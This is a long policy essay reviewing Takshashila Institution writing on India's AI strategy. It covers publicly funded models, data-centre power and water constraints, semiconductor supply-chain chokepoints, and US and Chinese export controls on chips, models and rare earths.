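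The exception is applications for people who cannot pay much. The March 2026 blog post gives the example of a farmer who photographs a diseased crop. A specialised model trained on local crops and pests identifies the problem, and a small language model explains the remedy aloud in the farmer's own language. Neither model has to be at the frontier of AI research, but the data to train the specialised one often does not exist. The government could pay for the data and buy the finished application, which are not obvious investments for an American AI company.

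Some national models could also pass Reddy's test. Krishnan says officials debated whether to rely on open-source models and focus on applications, then concluded that India also needed its own model for representation and long-term resilience. A foreign company may see little profit in a language whose speakers are poor. A public model for that language would fill a gap in the market, but one that duplicated what a free foreign model does well would not.

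### Electricity for data centres

Sen wrote three op-eds about data centres between December 2025 and February 2026. The first, in *Nikkei Asia*, called on India to modernise its power infrastructure. "Juice, Not Just Water", in *Moneycontrol*, described power as the true bottleneck. The third, in *The Indian Express*, discussed whether a tax holiday could make India a cloud hub, and its headline said that large data centres "need more".

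According to her October 2025 paper, India produces about 20% of the world's data but has about 1% of its data-centre capacity, or 1.2 gigawatts out of 114. Data centres are cheaper to build in India, at $7 per watt against $10 in the US, and grid electricity costs about the same in both countries. But India's grid loses 16.64% of its power in transmission and distribution, more than twice the global average, and frequent shortages force data centres to keep diesel generators.

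Grid power costs 8.5 cents per kilowatt-hour and diesel power costs 28. At those prices, a data centre drawing 120 megawatts all year would pay about $89 million for grid electricity. Running on diesel for one hour in twenty would add roughly $10 million. A profitable operator could probably absorb that, so the more serious problem is getting a large enough grid connection.

Forecasts of India's capacity in 2030 range from 5 to 17 gigawatts in Sen's paper, and ISAS, a research institute in Singapore, gives 6.5 (ISAS 2026). A February 2026 Takshashila Institution blog post assumes more than 9 gigawatts, which it estimates would require an extra 40–50 terawatt-hours a year when India is already 10 gigawatts short at the summer peak. The post says power infrastructure takes at least ten years to build, which seems too pessimistic, since the post also gives six years for a gas plant and about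 the same for a wind farm.

Until 2047, the tax holiday would exempt foreign cloud providers that use Indian data centres. The government's press office, PIB, says the aim is to give investors long-term certainty. The exemption makes a working data centre more profitable but does not help one that still needs a substation.

The comparison is harder for water. Sen estimates that each megawatt of capacity consumes 25.5 million litres a year, about as much as 500 people. Nine gigawatts would use about as much as 4.5 million people, which is little for India as a whole but a great deal for a few cities. Fatimah (2026) reports in *Data centers boom as water supply runs low* that more than half of the country's data centres are in regions already short of water. Sen's ranking is reasonable for the country, but in some places water may run short first. Air cooling saves water but tends to use more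 electricity, so easing one shortage can worsen the other.

Sen's preferred remedy is to make data centres above 5 megawatts buy bonds from NTPC, the state-controlled power company. The money would pay for renewable energy and a better grid, and the operators would earn interest. Buying the bonds would not by itself speed up permits or guarantee operators a grid connection.

The electricity shortage is unlikely to explain the IndiaAI portal's low use, however. Sen assumes that each advanced GPU draws 700 watts and that computing uses half of a data centre's power. On that basis, all 38,000 of the mission's GPUs would need about 53 megawatts, less than 5% of India's capacity. The shortage matters much more for the giant data centres that foreign cloud companies are planning.

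### Build or buy

Bhandari thinks India's AI strategy rests on the unexamined assumption that the country will always be able to buy chips abroad and build applications on foreign models. He warns that a future US administration could revive the AI Diffusion Framework and its limits on chip imports. He also cites India's exclusion from early access to Mythos and a later US government order that Anthropic suspend all foreign nationals' access to another model, Fable 5.

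Companies could cause similar trouble without any government order. An AI developer might bundle its model with its own applications, or with a mobile phone plan, and leave Indian start-ups competing against their supplier. Bhandari also doubts that subsidised access makes AI affordable for small firms while India imports GPUs at world prices. He compares such subsidies to subsidising a bus service on an expensive toll road.

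Bhandari's model for an alternative is ASML, the Dutch company that makes machines for printing circuits on chips. In the 1990s it was a distant third behind Nikon and Canon. It worked with the lens maker Zeiss, formed a research consortium in 1998 to develop printing with extreme ultraviolet light, and later worked with Intel, which wanted more than one supplier. ASML is now the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet machines. Bhandari wants India to find a difficult problem that the AI industry needs solved and work on it with partners until others depend on the result, rather than copy ASML's product.

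His main candidate is advanced packaging, which places several chips and their memory close together so that data moves between them faster. India could make interposers, the parts that connect the chips, with older manufacturing technology. It could also develop ways to cool the tightly packed chips. US export controls mostly cover other parts of the supply chain, so they would be less of an obstacle.

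Bhandari offers the India Semiconductor Mission, the government's programme to attract chip factories, as proof that this kind of industrial policy can work. He says it delivered, while the IndiaAI Mission bought GPUs. The comparison is a little generous to the semiconductor programme because, by his own account, the Micron plant in Gujarat and the Tata plant in Assam were still only close to commercial-scale production in July 2026. He also chose ASML as an example with hindsight, and he offers no way to tell the next ASML from an expensive failure.

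The March 2026 blog post had already argued that building every layer of AI may be beyond India, because the IndiaAI Mission has about $1.2 billion over five years while Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $91 billion on capital investment in 2025 alone. Bhandari's proposal is narrower, and close to the position of an earlier Takshashila Institution blog post. *Pathways to AI Sovereignty for India* recommends that India become good enough at some part of the supply chain that other countries would hesitate to act against it, though mainly through software skills and open-source work.

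Open models address part of his concern about access, but they still need chips to run on. Sen concludes that compute poses no significant risk "as long as India is not limited in purchasing GPUs", a condition Bhandari doubts will hold. If exports stopped, the GPUs already in India would keep working for some years, so they have some value as insurance. Reddy's test of what the private sector already provides does not count that value. But the government would need to keep that capacity available in a crisis, and for now it is encouraging suppliers to sell it abroad.

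The March post also counts using an American lab's frontier model as one possible path to sovereignty. Three months later, Business Today's *Why India's dependence on foreign AI is raising sovereignty concerns* (2026) described how a US restriction had strengthened the warning by Sarvam's Vivek Raghavan of "technological colonisation". If access ended, a hospital that had already tested an open-weight replacement could switch to it, while one that had built its systems around a single American model might need months. The post does not discuss who should pay to keep a replacement ready.

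## Chips, chokepoints and technology denial

Bhandari's worry about access to foreign chips applies to other countries too, since no country makes an advanced chip on its own. In *Why no country can be 'aatmanirbhar' in semiconductor sector*, an April 2025 article for the magazine *The Week*, Kotasthane concludes that India should not try to. *Aatmanirbhar* is Hindi for self-reliant, and the Indian government uses it for its policy of domestic production. Prime Minister Narendra Modi still holds to that aim, and said at the groundbreaking of a chip plant in February 2026 that India had to become self-reliant in chip manufacturing, according to the government magazine New India Samachar (2026).

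### One chip, many countries

Engineers use specialised design software to lay out the billions of transistors in an AI processor of the kind Nvidia sells. Nvidia is a "fabless" company, meaning it owns the design but no factory. It sends the design to a foundry, which prints the circuits onto silicon wafers using other companies' machines and materials. A packaging plant then cuts up the wafers, joins each processor to memory chips and tests the result. Several of these steps are chokepoints, meaning so few suppliers control them that those suppliers can cut others off.

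| Step | Main suppliers | India's position |
|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys and Cadence (US) | Customer |
| Chip design | Nvidia and other fabless companies, mostly American | About 20% of the world's design engineers, mostly working for foreign companies |
| Machines and materials | ASML (Netherlands), Japanese companies | Plans under the second semiconductor mission |
| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) | First commercial plant under construction |
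| Memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea) | Assembly only |
| Packaging and testing | TSMC for most AI chips, ASE (Taiwan) and Amkor (US) for many others | Micron's plant shipping, others under construction |

In *The Countries Behind AI's Chokepoints*, the blogger subrishastry points out that not even the US controls the whole supply chain. Nandi, writing for the Observer Research Foundation in Delhi, cites an estimate that inputs cross borders at least 70 times before a finished product reaches its user. Taiwan makes over 60% of the world's advanced chips. According to Kotasthane, this took three decades of steady investment, and Taiwan still depends on Dutch machines and on customers in the US and Europe.

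India is strongest in chip design. All 25 of the largest fabless companies have design centres in India, according to Kotasthane (2025), in *Siliconpolitik v2025*. In May 2025 a minister opened two centres, in Noida and Bengaluru, for designing 3-nanometre chips, PIB reports. (The nanometre figure is a rough label for a chip's generation, and smaller is newer.) But few of the designs belong to Indian companies. Takshashila Institution's *Should the US Sell Advanced GPUs to China?* (2026) quotes an official estimate that India's domestic chip-design companies together earned less than Rs 150 crore (1.5 billion rupees) a year.

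### Leverage

Kotasthane wants India to hold a strong position at several stages of the chip supply chain because this would give it leverage. Unlike a self-sufficient country, a country with leverage could not carry on if everyone else stopped selling to it, but others hesitate to cut it off because it supplies something they would struggle to replace. The Netherlands, for example, has a great deal of leverage through ASML but is far from self-sufficient.

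By that standard, India's design workforce is worth less than its size suggests. If the government disrupted the foreign design centres, Indian engineers would lose their jobs first, and the companies would still own the designs and could move the work. Kotasthane therefore wants Indian start-ups to design their own products. He doubts that the state-run centre in charge of the design incentives can manage this at the necessary scale.

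The two goals also call for different trade policies. A government seeking self-sufficiency might tax imports or reserve Indian-made chips for the Indian market. Kotasthane opposes both. Packaging plants import their wafers and materials, so high duties would make Indian assembly more expensive than its competitors', and foreign customers would depend on it less.

His preference for several stages spreads the risk, but it could leave India with a modest share of each and no customer that relies on it heavily. ASML, Bhandari's example, depends on a single step.

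### What India's chip programme has built

India joined Pax Silica, a US-led grouping on supply chains for AI and chips, on 20 February 2026. A week later, in the *Hindustan Times* op-ed *Why India's semiconductor story is a work in progress*, Kotasthane (2026) welcomed the easier access to chips, design software and equipment that membership should bring. He wrote that the "sole determinant" of success was now how quickly India carried out its own policies. He proposed judging the India Semiconductor Mission by four years of budget allocations and disbursements instead of speeches.

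The test is demanding because the government's headline figures are mostly promises of money that will be spent only as plants are built. By 2025 it had committed Rs 62,900 crore of the Rs 65,000 crore it had set aside for chip production, according to Outlook Business' *Govt Commits 97% of Funds Earmarked for Chip Manufacturing*. The same programme allotted Rs 1,000 crore to design incentives, about 1.3% of its Rs 76,000 crore total, although India is strongest in design.

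A second mission, with an outlay of Rs 127,500 crore, was approved in July 2026. The February budget had provided only Rs 1,000 crore for the mission's first year, according to Policy Circle's *India Semiconductor Mission enters the production phase*. That budget preceded the approval, so the next one will be a better guide to how fast the money will be spent.

Physical progress is uneven. PIB counted 12 approved projects in six states in August 2026, with investment commitments above Rs 1.64 lakh crore (1.64 trillion rupees). Two were in commercial production, according to *Finance Ministry Approves ₹1.25 Lakh Crore For India Semiconductor Mission 2.0*, a page by the brokerage Kotak Neo. One is presumably Micron's packaging plant in Gujarat, which had begun shipping memory modules by the time Modi inaugurated it in February, New India Samachar reported. Bhandari described the plant more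 cautiously in July, but both accounts can be true, since a plant can ship its first modules long before it reaches full volume.

Fabrication is much further off. Tata and the Taiwanese company PSMC plan to make 50,000 wafers a month at 28 nanometres. In 2025 Kotasthane expected production to be at least four years away, with a high defect rate once it began. Chips of that generation suit cars and appliances. TSMC has moved to 3 nanometres and beyond, so India would still have to import its AI processors even if the Tata plant succeeded completely.

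Carnegie Endowment's *India’s Semiconductor Mission* (2025) was more favourable, describing the mission as going well "and without major hiccups". That assessment is reasonable compared with India's earlier false starts, but such progress can still leave the country a long way from holding a chokepoint.

### The argument that denial backfires

The US has this kind of leverage and has used it against China since October 2022. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* describes the first controls as a shift from a mostly market-driven policy towards keeping control of the chokepoints. Takshashila's writers generally think this form of technology denial does more harm than good.

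Their early columns criticised the AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025, which sorted countries into three tiers. The US and 18 allies could buy chips freely, while China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes could buy none. India, in the middle tier, was capped at the equivalent of 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 2025 to 2027. The Trump administration repealed the rule in May 2025, shortly before it was due to take effect.

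Four op-eds make the argument. *Implications of the AI Diffusion Framework*, which the institution's website credits to Ashwin Prasad, appeared in *The Hindu* on 13 February 2025. *Fathoming America's plan to manage AI proliferation*, by Prasad, Reddy and Panicker, followed in the same paper that June. Goswami wrote the other two in April 2026. The *Moneycontrol* headline said that shifting American chip rules were "hurting allies more than China", and the *Deccan Herald* headline said that denial "needs a rethink". Two longer Takshashila papers, from May 2025 and April 2026, explain the reasoning.

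The April 2026 paper begins by claiming that **denying a country chips no longer stops it from building competitive AI**. It describes American policy as assuming that fewer chips mean less compute, and that less compute means weaker AI. The paper argues that the second assumption no longer holds, because Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek produced competitive models anyway, making up for weaker chips with more efficient designs, large engineering teams and plentiful electricity. India is short of electricity, so it could not easily copy the last of these.

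DeepSeek may show how far a good team can get with a large stock of American chips, rather than without them. Takshashila Institution's *What the Repeal of the US AI Diffusion Framework Means for India* says that DeepSeek trained its R1 model on a fraction of the compute OpenAI used. But another Takshashila Institution article, on whether the framework strictly capped India's purchases of advanced GPUs, cites reports that DeepSeek used the equivalent of some 50,000 H100s. A Takshashila Institution (2026) post also recounts a US congressional committee's finding that Nvidia had given the company extensive technical assistance.

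The writers also argue that **denying China chips speeds up its shift to domestic substitutes**. If China cannot rely on Nvidia, it has a strong reason to buy from Huawei, whose revenue pays for better chips, while Nvidia loses money it could have spent on research. The April paper repeats a point from Kotasthane and Manchi's book that keeping an adversary dependent on your products is an underrated strategy.

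The history of Nvidia's H20, a chip the company weakened to comply with the controls, fits this well. Washington banned its sale to China in April 2025 and allowed it again in July, and then Beijing told Chinese companies to stop buying it. But the episode also counts against resuming sales. If substitution sustains itself once started, as the paper says, selling China better chips now will not restore the old dependence. Washington reopened sales of the more powerful H200 in January 2026, with a 25% surcharge, but a month later it was unclear whether China would allow the imports. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) found that such moves sent "mixed signals" about what the US was trying to achieve.

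Finally, **third countries suffer and start to look for alternatives**. According to a summary by the exam-coaching site Legacy IAS, the February 2025 op-ed warned that American companies might invest less in India and that Indian talent might leave. *Fathoming America's plan* also warned that proposals to track chips' locations and monitor their use could drive even allies away from American hardware, according to SuperKalam's (2025) summary. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* similarly predicted that middle-tier countries would slowly drift out of American control and towards open models.

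The framework's harm to India was mostly hypothetical. The May 2025 paper concedes that the cap was far above Indian demand. That looked less certain by the end of the year, when the number of GPUs in the IndiaAI Mission alone was about three-quarters of the cap, though many were weaker than an H100. Indian companies could also have applied for licences beyond the cap. Carnegie Endowment (2025) favoured keeping a tiered system and treating partners such as India better, because dropping most controls would carry serious risks of its own.

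The evidence from Southeast Asia is firmer. In November 2026 Washington tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from using American chips in overseas data centres, according to Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026). Nvidia then halted shipments to buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to Gupta's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to four Southeast Asian countries* (2026). Some of those chips would have served Chinese companies, which were reportedly the main clients of Malaysia's new data centres. A Thai hospital or an Indonesian bank that wanted the same chips would be a clearer case of an innocent buyer harmed by the policy.

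### What the controls have slowed

The best evidence that the controls work comes from chip manufacturing. ASML cannot sell China its extreme ultraviolet machines, and SMIC, China's leading foundry, is stuck at 7 nanometres. The April 2026 paper accepts this and estimates that the US gained perhaps two or three years. The May 2025 paper puts Huawei's Ascend 910B at 280 to 400 teraflops, a measure of calculating speed, against 2,250 for Nvidia's Blackwell. In theory, it would take six to eight of the Huawei chips to match one Blackwell.

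Smuggling also suggests that companies need the restricted chips, since they rarely take legal risks for chips they can do without. The May 2025 paper instead treats it as a sign that the controls do not work. In November 2026, researchers found traces of restricted Blackwell chips in Chinese AI models, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026). Supporters of the controls can answer that the US should enforce them better.

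Yet after four years of controls, China's models are only slightly behind. In 2025 the congressional committee put China about three months behind the US. In December 2026 Sebastian Raschka calculated, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models on public benchmarks. In October the research group Epoch AI had put the gap for open-weight models in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

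The controls may still have had an effect, because without them there might be no lag at all. Chinese laboratories also train their models on American models' answers, a practice called distillation, which chip controls do not stop. Benchmarks measure a laboratory's best model, but a chip shortage also limits how many customers the laboratory can serve and how many experiments it can run.

So the controls have probably worked much better on chips than on models. ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank, concludes that the US should keep restricting chip-making machines, together with Japan and the Netherlands, but drop blanket limits on chips. The April 2026 Takshashila paper leans towards the same view. *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes* (Goswami, 2026), which covers nuclear, space, defence and computing technology, finds that denial succeeds only when several conditions coincide,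 which is rare. Chip-making machines may be such a case, because a single company makes the most advanced ones, its government cooperates, and years of effort have not produced a substitute.

### Why AI is unlike fissile material

Washington issued an order to Anthropic in June 2026, and Beijing had restricted foreign travel by leading AI engineers. In an op-ed in *The Indian Express* on 22 June, Bharath Reddy criticised both governments for an "outdated arms race mindset". He prefers to call the contest a "geopolitical innovation race", in which many public and private actors compete and collaborate, according to *On AI, US & China have an outdated arms race mindset*, SuperKalam's summary for exam candidates.

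As in his March column, he rejects the comparison with nuclear weapons, this time because AI is easy to reproduce and constantly spreading. Producing uranium for a bomb requires a large, conspicuous plant, and each kilogram can be used only once, whereas anyone who has the file containing a model's parameters can copy it almost for free.

Reddy's contrast holds for finished models but less well for the chips that train the next one. Advanced chips are scarce, physical and traceable enough that American lawmakers have proposed putting location tracking in them. The contrast is therefore a better argument against hoarding models than against controlling hardware.

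According to the same summary, he advises India to put diffusion before denial, coalitions before self-sufficiency, and open models before closed ones. He suggests sharing development costs with the European Union. The EU would be a useful partner because it has ASML, though it is less obvious what India would offer in return beyond engineers and a large market. He also recommends open standards such as RISC-V, a set of basic chip instructions that needs no licence from Intel or Arm.

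Abhay Karandikar, a member of the government think tank NITI Aayog, drew the opposite lesson from the Anthropic order and said India would have to become self-reliant in technology, according to PSU Watch's *US AI export controls wake up call for India to be self-reliant*. Seth (2026) reports in *US assures India over AI 'kill switch' as 'Pax Silica' expands* that Washington assured New Delhi its access to AI would continue. A later administration could easily withdraw that assurance. The April 2026 paper had already advised India to use Pax Silica to negotiate guaranteed access to compute, because membership alone does not secure any particular volume or price.

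The same paper says India should reduce its dependence on CUDA, the Nvidia software that most AI developers use to program GPUs. It recommends funding open-source software that would let an AI program run on different makers' chips. This would cost far less than a chip factory and would give Indian buyers more bargaining power with Nvidia. It would offer less protection against an American export ban, since Nvidia's main rivals are also American and the paper rules out Huawei's chips on security grounds.

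### When China does the restricting

The paper recommends using American, Chinese and Indian models side by side. Chinese open-weight models run on non-Chinese hardware, so India can use them without depending on Chinese chips. The paper makes an exception for defence, intelligence and critical infrastructure, because hidden behaviour planted during training can survive later adjustment.

That strategy depends on China continuing to release models. Takshashila Institution's *China Touts AI Clout, But Its Openness Won’t Last* (2026) predicted in July that Beijing would limit its openness, perhaps through licences or delayed releases. On 16 October the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, the draft exempts technology that is already public and offers simplified licences for open-source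 exports. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* adds that exporters must register in advance until a final list takes effect.

The list of articles in Takshashila Institution's *Artificial Intelligence* shows that Takshashila's writers responded quickly. Bharath Reddy and Kotasthane had published the paper "Narratives and Chokepoints in AI Geopolitics" three days before the announcement. On 20 October *The Indian Express* ran Reddy's op-ed "China's AI export order is a switch, not a wall". Goswami's blog post "You cannot embargo a download" followed a week later.

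Goswami's title is true of every model India already has, but it doesn't help with next year's. In June, Reddy argued for open models on the grounds that no single government could switch them off. However, a government can stop its companies from releasing new ones, and a downloaded model becomes more outdated each month. Open weights therefore protect users better against sudden loss of access than against gradually falling behind.

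If technology denial backfires on Washington, it should also backfire on Beijing, probably faster. Few companies can replace TSMC, but many can train a good open-weight model, so foreign developers who lost access to Chinese releases could switch to other suppliers. The draft's exemptions suggest that Beijing knows this.

### Minerals and Chinese investment

China has a stronger chokepoint in rare earths, the metals used in powerful magnets for motors and electronics, because it refines most of the world's supply. Kotasthane wrote three op-eds on minerals with colleagues for *Hindustan Times*, according to the Takshashila Institution's press list. The first, with Baid in December 2025, had a headline about ensuring "sufficiency". In the second, in February 2026, he and Baid called for a "recycling thrust", and in the third, in June, he and Shobhankita Reddy called for making a critical minerals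 deal work.

The same author argued in *The Week* that no country can be self-reliant in chips, but "sufficiency" is more plausible for magnets, which take far fewer steps to make than processors, and India has its own rare-earth deposits. Recycling adds a source that no foreign government can shut off, although it can yield only as much metal as people throw away. In April 2026, Kotasthane and Amit Kumar also applied the argument about denial to China in a *ThinkChina* article headlined "China's critical minerals export ban falls short".

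That month the same two authors wrote "Opening the doors for Chinese investment again, with caution" for *Hindustan Times*. Chinese investment can make India less vulnerable to Chinese chokepoints if it moves a step of the supply chain into India. China can withhold a shipment of magnets more easily than a magnet factory in Gujarat, and the factory's Chinese owner would lose money in a dispute, which gives India some leverage.

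They fit badly if the factory only assembles Chinese parts. More Indian jobs would then depend on Chinese shipments, giving Beijing more leverage. A sensible screening rule would be based on how long a plant could keep running without Chinese inputs, spare parts and engineers. It would be stricter for telecoms equipment and power grids, where sabotage is a danger as well as interrupted supply.
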